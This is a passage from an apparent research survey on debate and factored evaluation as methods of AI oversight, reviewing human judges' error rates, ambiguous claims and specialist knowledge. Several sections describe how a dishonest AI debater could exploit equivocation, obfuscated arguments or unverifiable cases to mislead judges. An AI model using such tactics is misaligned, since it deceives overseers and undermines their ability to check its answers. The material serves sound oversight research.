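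When the expert and the agent disagreed, the expert's final answer was right in 51 of 63 cases, or 81 per cent. Like a debate judge, the expert had to choose between two verdicts on the same claim, although one of them was the expert's own. The agent alone was right on 73 per cent of the sentences, so in this round the experts did better with the agent's help than either the experts or the agent had done alone.

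The experts stayed wrong on all 16 sentences that both they and the agent had misjudged. An opponent who shares the judge's mistake gives the judge no reason to reconsider. Even though the agent was trying to be right, it misled the experts on four of the 23 sentences where it was wrong and they had been right. An agent trained to win would presumably mislead them more often.

The same experts saw the same sentences in each round, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look or from growing familiarity with the reports and the literature. No comparison group re-examined the sentences without the agents' evidence. The first audit offers some sign that the evidence mattered, because every correction followed a correct verdict from the agent. But when the agent made the same mistake as the expert, the expert had no particular reason to look again, so the lack of corrections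 in those cases does not show that a second look is useless.

The experts spent 65.5 per cent of their time on the unaided round and 34.5 per cent on the three audits, which suggests that checking someone else's evidence is much quicker than finding it. Skipping some of the disputes saved effort but reduced accuracy. In a simulation, final accuracy fell from 90.9 per cent to 89.5 per cent when a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round were reviewed, and to 85.3 per cent when half were.

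### Wrong labels in fact-checking collections

Researchers test automatic fact-checkers against human labels. Several teams have found errors in those labels, which gives another indication of how often people misjudge single facts.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) drew 160 items from each of four collections. Each item pairs a source text with a statement, and its label says whether the two are consistent, so annotators don't have to search for evidence. Four AI models judged the items again. Where their combined verdict contradicted the label, two of the researchers judged the item independently, without seeing the label or the models' verdict, and then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

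| Collection | Type of statement | Models contradicted the label | Label wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |

In BEGIN, for example, a source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016. The sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled inconsistent with that text, a mistake that takes no expertise to spot.

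These shares omit any wrong label that the models agreed with, because nobody rechecked those items. The new labels were also open to dispute, since the two researchers initially agreed on only 76 per cent of the items they judged, and on 93 per cent after discussion.

Nahum and colleagues also hired workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 100 items from each collection, with three people per item. Two workers labelling the same item agreed 60.5 per cent of the time, and their kappa was 0.07, so they agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. The researchers had already thrown out many careless answers. But they had required few qualifications, and workers who completed more items did better, so stricter selection and practice would probably help.

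*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the datasets it used contain claims without proper grounding, and that strict AI models may reject claims that are merely debatable. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) describes severe quality problems in misinformation data and warns that evaluating systems against such labels can lead to invalid conclusions. Neither finding measures how often human annotators make errors.

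The collections can also be very lopsided. BingCheck, one of the collections Xie and colleagues used, originally had 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, so an annotator could be highly accurate on it and still miss most of the false claims.

Huang and colleagues relabelled items from three more collections after their AI agent had contradicted the original labels:

- **SciFact**, which contains scientific claims and the abstracts that should settle them. The agent contradicted 29 of 188 labels. In 12 cases, the abstract did not justify the label. Experts compared the two explanations for the other 17 without knowing which was which. They sided with the agent in four cases and the original label in six, and could not decide the rest. At least 16 labels, or 8.5 per cent, were therefore wrong or unjustified.
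- **ExpertQA**, in which experts had rated sentences written by AI models. From those rated definitely correct or definitely incorrect, Huang and colleagues sampled 100 of each, and the agent contradicted 90 of the 200 ratings. They set aside 14 sentences that made no checkable claim, and had experts relabel 30 of the remaining 76 without seeing either answer. The experts sided with the agent in 28 cases.
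- **Factcheck-Bench**, which contains claims from AI-written answers. The agent contradicted 36 of 200 labels, and the researchers attributed 32 of these conflicts, or 16 per cent of the sample, to faulty labels or unclear claims.

The researchers had built the agent that these reviews favoured, and they judged the Factcheck-Bench cases themselves. The experts who relabelled ExpertQA could use search engines and AI tools, and may have repeated the agent's mistakes. If the other 46 disputed ratings followed the same pattern as the 30, about 35 per cent of the sampled ratings would be wrong, but that figure depends on a small set of cases that are hard to settle.

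Some of the SciFact labels were wrong only because the annotators looked at a single abstract. One claim was that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for the gene's common variants, and the annotators labeled the claim "true". But the wider literature shows that a rare variant does raise the risk, so the claim about the gene as a whole is false. Another claim was that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in adults. Earlier studies supported this, but a 2024 study with a longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A judge who saw only the older evidence would have had good reason to accept the claim.

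### Error and disagreement rates side by side

Averaging the rates below would not be meaningful, because some measure disagreement between annotators and others measure errors against a known or corrected answer. The judges also had very different evidence.

| Task | Judge | Evidence | Source of truth | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts in biographies (Min and colleagues) | Freelance fact-checkers | English Wikipedia | None; a second annotator for comparison | 4–12% disagreement |
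| Biography facts labelled "not supported" (Min and colleagues) | Freelance fact-checkers | English Wikipedia | Researchers' review | 10% wrong (3 of 30) |
| Atomic facts in biographies (Zhao and colleagues) | Three trained students | Whole internet | None; the students compared with one another | 13% not unanimous |
| The same biography facts (Zhao and colleagues) | Automatic FActScore | One Wikipedia page | Students' majority label | 30% mismatch, not a human error rate |
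| Sentences in research reports (Huang and colleagues) | PhD students in their own fields, unaided | Published literature | Answers known in advance, 84% of them "unsupported" | 39% wrong |
| The same sentences after three audits (Huang and colleagues) | The same PhD students | Published literature and AI agents' evidence | The same known answers | 9% wrong |
| Consistency with a source text, four collections (Nahum and colleagues) | Original annotators | The source text | Researchers' review of labels that AI models contradicted | 6–21% wrong |
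| Consistency with a source text, the same collections (Nahum and colleagues) | Online workers with few qualifications | The source text | None; the workers compared with one another | 39.5% disagreement between pairs |
| Scientific claims in SciFact (Huang and colleagues) | Original annotators | One abstract | Review of labels that an AI agent contradicted | At least 8.5% wrong or unjustified |
| Claims in Factcheck-Bench (Huang and colleagues) | Original annotators | Not restricted to one supplied text | Researchers' review of labels that an AI agent contradicted | 16% faulty or unclear |

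## Claims with more than one fair reading

Two judges can give opposite answers to the same claim without either being wrong. "The expedited passport service takes two weeks" is short, and a judge could look it up in a minute. But it could mean that the office processes an application within two weeks of receiving it, or that the traveller has the passport within two weeks of posting the form. If the office takes exactly two weeks and the post takes four days each way, the first reading is true and the second is false.

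### Why judges read a claim differently

Some claims leave out a detail that determines whether they are true. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, give the example "the legal drinking age is 18", which is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States, so naming the country settles the dispute.

Other claims contain a vague word. *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) discusses the claim that the king of Cambodia has power. The constitution gives him no political power, but one king, Norodom Sihanouk, had a good deal of influence over the government. The answer depends on whether influence counts as power.

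Judges may also apply different standards of proof. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) includes an example in which a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. She probably is, but the description doesn't establish it, so whether a judge accepts the claim depends on whether they require it to be certain or only likely.

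Competent speakers who read a sentence carefully can still differ over what a word in it implies. Given the sentence "He confessed that he took the money," some readers conclude that he took it, while others allow for a false confession.

### How often readers split

Researchers have studied such splits with a task called natural language inference, in which a person reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. This is close to judging a single step of an argument.

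Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 500 sentence pairs from five collections and asked 50 online workers per pair to rate, on a slider, how likely the second sentence was given the first. After removing unreliable workers and those who had rated too few pairs, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If people disagreed only because of random error, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. If people understood the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both patterns to some of the ratings and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One cluster was enough for most pairs, but for 20 per cent, a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. One such pair divided people over whether swatting something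 has to be forceful.

In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. They compared two single words, two sentences containing those words, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. For example, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it ruled out picnicking. Longer passages take more effort to read, which may explain part of the increase in variance. But effort alone should not split the ratings into two clusters, and the clusters were more distinct with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

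Nie and colleagues collected 100 judgments for each of 3,113 pairs from two of the same collections. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, about 15 per cent of each collection. Workers had to pass a test before starting. They were then given occasional easy pairs as a check, and got about 92 per cent of these right.

For some pairs, the larger group mostly agreed. Three of the original five annotators had accepted that the woman with headphones was listening to music, but only seven of the 100 workers did, under instructions to accept only what was "definitely correct". Workers were divided on other pairs. Given a description of a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, 50 accepted that the person was falling to safety and 50 said that this was neither definitely right nor definitely wrong.

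A second group of 100 workers then judged 200 pairs from each collection. Their most common answer matched the first group's on 94 per cent of the pairs from one collection and 86 per cent of those from the other, so the splits were mostly due to the sentences rather than to who judged them. But the judgments were quick, with a median of 10 to 13 seconds per pair, and some people might have agreed if they had thought for longer.

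People also disagree about fact-checking claims. Thorne and colleagues made claims out of yes-or-no search-engine questions. Online workers then read sections of Wikipedia and labelled each as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. At least two workers judged each section, and five did if the first two found relevant evidence. The workers agreed unanimously on 63,201 sections and disagreed on between 24 and 37 per cent of the total, depending on how far the published categories of disagreement overlap. In 6,248 sections, one worker chose "supported" and another "refuted".

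Few of these disagreements seem to have come from workers who ignored the rules. Thorne and colleagues reviewed over 12,000 pieces of work and found that only 3.2 per cent violated the instructions. For 15 per cent of the claims, one section of Wikipedia supported the claim and another refuted it, because the answer varied with the place or time.

AmbiFC is a later version of this collection. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos cite a 2024 analysis of it by Glockner and colleagues as showing that ambiguous language caused much of the disagreement. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos also had two people with graduate training in language sciences label 27 claims and 108 rewritten versions of them. These two took more care than an online worker with a few seconds per item, and their kappa was 0.66, well above chance but far from full agreement.

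Judges can persistently disagree about a claim that has only one fair reading. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a study in which annotators disagreed even though usually only one answer was correct. They had trouble imagining a situation other than the one that first came to mind.

### True facts about different people

Readers can also be confused when every claim is clear enough to check. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes an AI-written biography of Dick Hanley, which said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but they belong to two men with the same name. The swimmer was born in 1936, and the one in American football died in 1970. A reader would conclude that one man had died in his thirties.

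FActScore, the method that checks each atomic fact separately, gives this biography 100 per cent. Chiang and Lee changed the method so that all the facts a reader would attribute to one person must be true of the same person. They then collected 500 names shared by several people with Wikipedia pages, 4.6 people per name on average. Three freelancers checked 100 biographies from each of three AI models, using both methods:

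| Model | Facts supported when checked separately | Facts supported when tied to one person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu when the freelancers checked each fact separately, but lower when they checked them all against one person. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may mix up different people less often. But Chiang and Lee chose names that were easy to confuse, and a dishonest debater could do the same.

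Factored evaluation is especially vulnerable to ambiguous claims. If one judge checks the year of birth and another the year of death, both can correctly say yes without seeing enough to notice that the dates belong to two different men. Judges who check facts separately can also miss a false link between them. Chiang and Lee point out that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan and that about 14 million people live in Tokyo, but the first fact is not the reason for the second.

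### What a 60 to 40 split could mean

Suppose 60 of 100 judges accept the claim that the expedited service takes two weeks, and 40 reject it. If the claim has only one fair reading, at least 40 judges are wrong. If their errors are random and each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If the judges share the same error, the majority may just as easily be wrong.

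If the claim has two fair readings, perhaps nobody is wrong. The 60 may be thinking of the time at the office, and the 40 of the time until the passport arrives. Polling more people would then give a more precise estimate of how many prefer each reading, but it wouldn't help determine when the passport will arrive.

The two causes can also combine. If 62 or 63 judges take the reading on which the claim is true, and a tenth of all the judges slip up, the result is again about 60 to 40, with ten judges in error. So the same split is compatible with an error rate of 40 per cent, 10 per cent or zero. Further questions can help to tell the cases apart:

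| Further test | If the 40 slipped at random | If the 40 share a false belief | If there are two fair readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 100 new judges | About 60 to 40 | About 60 to 40 | About 60 to 40 |
| Ask the same judges again later | About 48 change their answer | Few change their answer | Few change their answer |
| Spell out each reading and ask about both | Judges still split | Judges still split | Nearly all say yes to one and no to the other |
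| Show judges the decisive evidence | Most come to agree | Most come to agree | Judges still split on the original wording |

If judges have a 40 per cent chance of a slip each time and don't remember their first answer, the probability that a judge gives one right and one wrong answer is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. This is where the figure of 48 comes from.

Asking new judges doesn't show why judges disagree, so the repeated splits Nie and colleagues found could include errors as well as differences in interpretation. The two clusters Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found are better evidence against random mistakes, but a shared mistake could also produce a second cluster. Spelling out the readings is the most informative test, but someone has to notice both readings first.

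### How a debater can profit from both readings

A judge who must answer yes or no can't report that a claim is true in one sense and false in another. The theoretical model with a random oracle doesn't capture this ambiguity either, because Alice's correct prediction is 60 per cent whatever the reason for the split.

Suppose that the traveller's flight leaves in 16 days, and that Bob's case for Bali contains two steps:

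- The expedited service takes two weeks.
- If the expedited service takes two weeks, the passport will arrive before the flight.

With four days of post each way, the passport will arrive after 22 days, so the traveller will miss the flight. No single reading of "takes two weeks" makes both steps true. If it means the time at the office, only the first step is true, and if it means the time until the passport arrives, only the second is.

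Suppose 60 per cent of judges think of the office and 40 per cent think of delivery. In factored evaluation, the first step then passes with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. So 24 per cent of reviews would pass both steps and accept Bob's argument, even though no judge had made a mistake. A single person who judged both steps, using the same reading for both, would never accept it.

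A debate can be worse, because Bob can wait to see which step Alice disputes. If she disputes the first, he says he meant the time at the office and quotes the office's website. If she disputes the second, he says he meant the time until delivery. The debate follows only the step she disputes, so the judge hears just one of these defences and can't see that it contradicts the other.

The same trick works in a debate about counting primes. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater says there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first count, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each count is correct on one reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice.

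A claim with two fair readings can also hurt an honest debater. If Bob says the office takes two weeks and draws no false conclusion from it, Alice can still call his claim a false promise about delivery, and a judge who reads it that way will side with her.

### Defining terms before the argument

The rules could require Bob to say what "takes two weeks" covers before Alice chooses a step to dispute. This would solve the passport case. It would also help with standards of proof, since a judge could be told to accept a claim only if it is at least 90 per cent likely. But the debaters would have to foresee which words will matter, because a long argument contains too many to define, and the definitions would use words that may need defining too.

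*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes a method called cross-examination that avoids defining everything in advance. Alice may question a copy of Bob as he was earlier in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. She could ask it whether the two weeks include the post. The copy does not know which step she will dispute, so it cannot pick the reading that suits the dispute. An honest debater who has used the phrase in one sense throughout can answer without risk.

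This works only if Alice sees the ambiguity and asks about it. The experimenters must also be able to return the debater to an earlier state, which is possible with an AI system but not with a person. An honest debater may also use a word in two senses where the context makes each one clear, so a change of meaning doesn't always indicate dishonesty.

### Rewriting the claim to stand alone

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos tested whether people can rewrite contested claims to have only one reading. They mostly chose the AmbiFC claims with the most disagreement and asked online workers to revise each one until the evidence clearly supported it. Another worker then judged the new version and revised it if necessary, up to three times. The finished collection has 1,501 items.

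A single revision was enough for about half of the claims. The rewritten claims were nearly 50 per cent longer than the originals. Other workers reviewed a sample of 50 items and rated 82 per cent of the human revisions as good, compared with 72 per cent of those by the best AI model, which is small by current standards.

Rewriting a claim can introduce new mistakes. One test item contained the claim that gold is the highest award an album can get, but the evidence went on to list platinum, multi-platinum and finally diamond. About a fifth of the workers rewrote the claim to say that platinum or multi-platinum was the highest, apparently because they stopped reading once they had enough evidence to reject the original.

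A rewritten claim can also be true but no longer support the argument. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos asked for a version that the evidence supported, whatever the original speaker had meant. The claim that the king of Cambodia has power became the claim that he "has no political power, but has had influence". If an argument depended on his being able to veto a law, the new claim would not support it. In the passport example, changing Bob's first step to "the office takes two weeks" makes it true, but someone then has to check the second step against the new wording.

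### Allowing "undetermined"

With a third answer, judges would not have to force an ambiguous claim into yes or no, but people disagree about when to use it. When Thorne and colleagues offered a neutral label, 83 per cent of the conflicts they counted were between "neutral" and one of the other two answers.

"Undetermined" also covers two problems, ambiguous wording that needs to be made clearer and missing evidence that calls for a better source. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos gave workers separate labels for these, "ambiguous" and "unsubstantiated", and found them particularly hard to tell apart. Workers sometimes needed several rounds of revision to agree on an ambiguous claim.

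A more useful answer would name the conflict. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues developed a method that explains an AI model's uncertainty by describing how pieces of evidence agree or conflict. They argue that users can't resolve a disagreement from only a number or a hedge. Other recent work is about finding contested items in advance. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity in language inference, and *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) deals with predicting where people's ratings will diverge.

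The rules must also specify who loses when the answer is "undetermined". If the proposer loses, an opponent can defeat a true claim by inventing a second reading that sounds fair. If the opponent loses, a dishonest proposer has a reason to be vague. Sending the claim back for rewriting avoids both outcomes but makes the debate longer.

### Taking the judge's reading as the standard

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues have the judge decide which debater gave "the most true, useful information", which does not strictly require a ruling on truth. On this view, a judge who has heard both readings can choose the one that best fits the question. That seems reasonable in the king of Cambodia example, since whether influence counts as power may depend only on what the person asking wanted to know.

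It works less well if different judges choose different readings, as the 24 per cent of false acceptances in the passport example shows. Judges may also agree on the wrong reading. The traveller wants to catch a flight, so the reading that matters is the time until delivery, even if most people would think of the office first. A judge can work this out only by knowing what the claim is for. The judge can see this from the rest of the argument in a debate, but not in factored evaluation.

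## Claims that need specialist knowledge

A claim can have one clear meaning and still require knowledge the judge lacks. Li and colleagues give an example in which an AI agent has written a paper in quantitative social science and an opponent disputes one of its statistical assumptions. The agent replies that most published papers support the assumption. The opponent picks one of those papers, and the judge must decide whether "this published paper is correct and supports the claim". The judge could easily get the paper, but would need training in the field to tell whether it is correct.

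Suppose a paper reports that students remembered more after drinking ordinary coffee than after decaffeinated coffee. A lay judge can find the number of students in the text and check that the percentages match the counts, but is less likely to ask whether the students were regular coffee drinkers. If they were, the decaffeinated group may have done worse because of withdrawal, and caffeine may not have improved anyone's memory. Li and colleagues mention another fault that may leave no trace in the finished paper, in which a researcher calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and then analyses only the most surprising one.

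An opponent can help by naming the fault. Once the opponent has brought up withdrawal, the judge only has to decide whether it is strong enough to explain the difference between the groups. But the evidence on that is in other papers, which may also be wrong. The claim that nothing else explains the result is harder to break into smaller claims, because it covers explanations that nobody has mentioned.

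### How often arguments end in such claims

Nobody appears to have published a count of the claims that need specialist knowledge. Theorists haven't needed one, because they assume an oracle that answers every question it receives. The experiments with hidden stories used texts that anyone can read, so judges didn't need specialist knowledge.

A count could start from the complete argument trees of real disputes in several fields, such as medicine, law and software. Researchers would sort the leaves into four classes: common knowledge, lookup, calculation and specialist judgment. Barnes and colleagues used a suitable question in their physics debates. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the debaters disagree about whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. An argument that it stays the same could rest on these four claims:

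| Leaf claim | Class | What a lay judge would need |
|---|---|---|
| Melting does not change the weight of the ice | Common knowledge | Nothing |
| A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water | Lookup | A physics textbook |
| A bubble of 20 cubic centimetres holds about 0.025 grams of air | Calculation | The density of air and one multiplication |
| No other effect changes the level enough to matter | Specialist judgment | Experience with similar problems |

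The researchers could check their sorting by giving each leaf to specialists and to lay judges with web access and a time limit. Sorting by eye would not be enough, because people who know a subject tend to forget what others find hard about it. A leaf would count as needing specialist knowledge if the specialists agreed on the answer and the lay judges often got it wrong. If the specialists disagreed with each other, the claim might be ambiguous or unsettled, and training the judge would not help.

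The share of all leaves that need a specialist matters for factored evaluation, while the share of debates that end on such a leaf matters for debate. The second share could be much higher, because a dishonest debater who expected to do better before a confused judge could steer the debate towards one of these leaves.

The study need not be very large, since about 400 leaves would be enough to estimate a share of 20 per cent to within four percentage points. Researchers would need more if the leaves came from only a few arguments, because leaves from the same argument tend to require the same knowledge.

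### What happened in the physics debates

The nearest thing to evidence on how often such claims arise comes from OpenAI's physics debates. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because the answers depend on concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

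Their early, free-form debates fell short of this. Online workers rushed through the task, so the team switched to very capable and motivated judges who could question the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the results were unreliable. Lack of knowledge was only one cause. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and used words in more than one sense. They also broke problems down so that every claim was true but the claims together pointed to the wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues did not publish the judges' accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

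*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes later debates with stricter rules and more carefully chosen judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges could therefore follow an argument but did not know much physics.

Honest arguments for these judges were long. Two had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree complete. In an argument about icebergs, the honest side had written more than 20 claims and reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest side would probably have lost if one of those claims had gone to the judge, because nobody had worked out which Wikipedia passages could support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

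Judges also had to be very confident about the leaves. In the two longer trees, the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities on any leaf was between nearly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Their scoring rule explains why. It rewards whichever debater's probability fits the facts better. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim is 99.9 per cent likely, the opponent says 96 per cent, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. If the claim is true, the honest debater gains ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04. If it is false, the honest debater loses ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7. With *r* as the judge's confidence that the claim is true, the two debaters come out level when

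0.04*r* = 3.7(1 − *r*),

which gives an *r* of about 0.989. A judge who is 95 per cent sure of a true claim would therefore side with the debater who understated it.

Such a small difference matters because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. A debater who assigns a 4 per cent chance of error to each of 30 independent steps is claiming a 71 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. To reject that claim, a lay judge would have to be almost certain about points of physics they had only just learned.

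A 2024 test in which AI models debated about code before people with no coding experience also had mostly negative results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites the test, calls for experiments with people to establish whether human judges are accurate enough.

### The case that teaching can close the gap

Experts were once lay people who learned from teachers and textbooks, and debaters could teach a lay judge the same things. They would need to cover only what is relevant to the claim. To judge the caffeine paper, a person might need only two paragraphs on withdrawal and the results of a few earlier experiments.

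Debate also keeps the lesson short, because the judge follows only one path through the argument. On this view, if a claim still needs a specialist, the debaters have not yet broken it down far enough. This fits the earlier argument that a chain of steps humans can judge should exist.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, states the hope behind this approach, which is that for every answer people rely on, the process would end at a point where a human fully understands why the answer is correct, with little deference to the AI system.

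Teaching judges can also take little time per dispute if many disputes need the same knowledge. Twenty hours of statistics lessons, spread over 1,000 disputes, comes to 72 seconds per dispute. Teaching takes too long to be practical if every dispute needs a different lesson, which is more likely when the questions come from many fields.

### The case that some expertise cannot be unpacked

Barnes and Christiano argue that experts often have good reason to be 90 per cent confident in an answer, but that they can much less often write an argument for it that a lay person could check step by step in a reasonable time. An argument that is short when it uses expert concepts may be far longer when written for a lay person without them.

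The expert's trust in those concepts may also come from experience. In a discussion of their findings, one side imagines a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach to a new problem will get messy while another will be clean. The physicist may be right, but has no list of premises to give a judge. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. They see debate as a way to check the first kind.

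Tacit knowledge can sometimes be tested even if nobody can explain it. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos clearly showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The team dropped the question because they wanted to study reasoning, but a judge could have settled what happens by watching the videos.

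A radiologist who cannot explain a diagnosis might show that she was right about 480 of 500 earlier scans. A judge could look up that record, which would support trusting her in general but would not show that she is right about this scan. A similar record would be weaker support for trusting an AI system that had a reason to mislead people only in cases nobody could check.

Even if the argument can be broken down to the judge's level, the obfuscated arguments problem described earlier remains. A physicist does not think in steps small enough for a lay judge to follow, so they may be unable to say which step is false. Breaking an argument into steps a lay judge can read therefore does not ensure that an expert can find its mistakes.

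Barnes and Christiano expect less trouble when the lay argument follows the structure of the expert's concepts and the expert can convince the judge that it does. Nobody knows how often this happens, and the physics questions came from one textbook-like source. The fact that human experts learn from teachers does not settle the dispute about tacit expertise, because much of that learning is practice on problems with known answers, which a judge in a single debate does not get.

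### Lay judges on unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested lay people on questions with no hidden text. The 507 participants, recruited online, judged claims about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each person was given only one topic and told not to look anything up.

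Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can fly at the speed of sound. Carro and colleagues aimed for about half of the judges in each condition to hold the false belief. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. The researchers wrote the second statement, which was false, to fit the false general belief.

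Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde's commercial service. The other replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. After reading the debate, participants chose again.

| What participants saw | Number of judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
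| Debate, judges with a true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with a false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, both groups | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is statistically significant (*p* = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Part of the rise may reflect the low starting point. The judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because nearly half held a belief that pointed them to the wrong statement. A debate that only made these judges doubt themselves would have brought their score closer to 50 per cent.

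The judges' changes of mind suggest that the debate did more than that. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 (35 per cent) switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right at first (11 per cent) switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one: 44 per cent of those who were right at first changed their answer, compared with 41 per cent of those who were wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

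The final accuracy was still low, at 57.6 per cent. With 92 judges, that result is compatible with a true rate between about 47 and 68 per cent, a range that includes chance. The final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance in samples of this size.

Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered before discussing it with anyone. Including them brings the total to 324 judges, which makes the estimate firmer. Their accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent. That is probably better than chance, but about two in five judges still chose the wrong statement after hearing both sides.

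More confident judges were more often right. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up fewer than three in ten judges. The rise on a different question within the same topic was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the idea that judges had learned about the subject.

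The experiment has some bearing on specialist claims, but less than its choice of topics suggests. One pair of statements is about whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of energy or failed to sustain any reaction. This would be a lookup claim in the classification above, since anyone with a search engine could settle it, and it was hard only because participants could not look it up. The researchers also wrote the statements from specialist sources without having experts check them.

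### What panels of judges added

Carro and colleagues also asked whether several lay judges would do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate separately, and worked out how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debates and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent (*p* = .028 for both methods). Weighted voting was therefore right in two more groups than a simple majority.

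Voting raises accuracy about as much as it would if the judges' errors were independent. In that case, three judges who each had a 58.6 per cent chance of being right would reach the right majority verdict 62.8 per cent of the time.

Shared beliefs limited the benefit. After the debate, weighted voting was right 86 per cent of the time in groups where most members had started with a true general belief, but only 44 per cent of the time where most had started with a false one.

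Discussion did not help either. In a separate condition, small groups of people discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. When one person discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues ran similar panels of AI judges, but told each judge to hold a true or false general belief. In mixed panels of seven judges based on different models, discussing the debate raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Seven copies of the same model got slightly worse. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels of three copies, a lone correct judge gave in more often (26 per cent) than a lone incorrect one (18 per cent), but in mixed panels the lone incorrect judge gave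 in more often. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain their advantage.

Before debate, AI judges that were not instructed to hold a particular belief were much more accurate than people, probably because they had seen the facts in training. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the drop was not statistically significant.

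### Judges who already had an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, reported higher accuracy on a subject that people knew more about. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. One claim they assessed was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks, which a person could get wrong even if they firmly believed that masks work.

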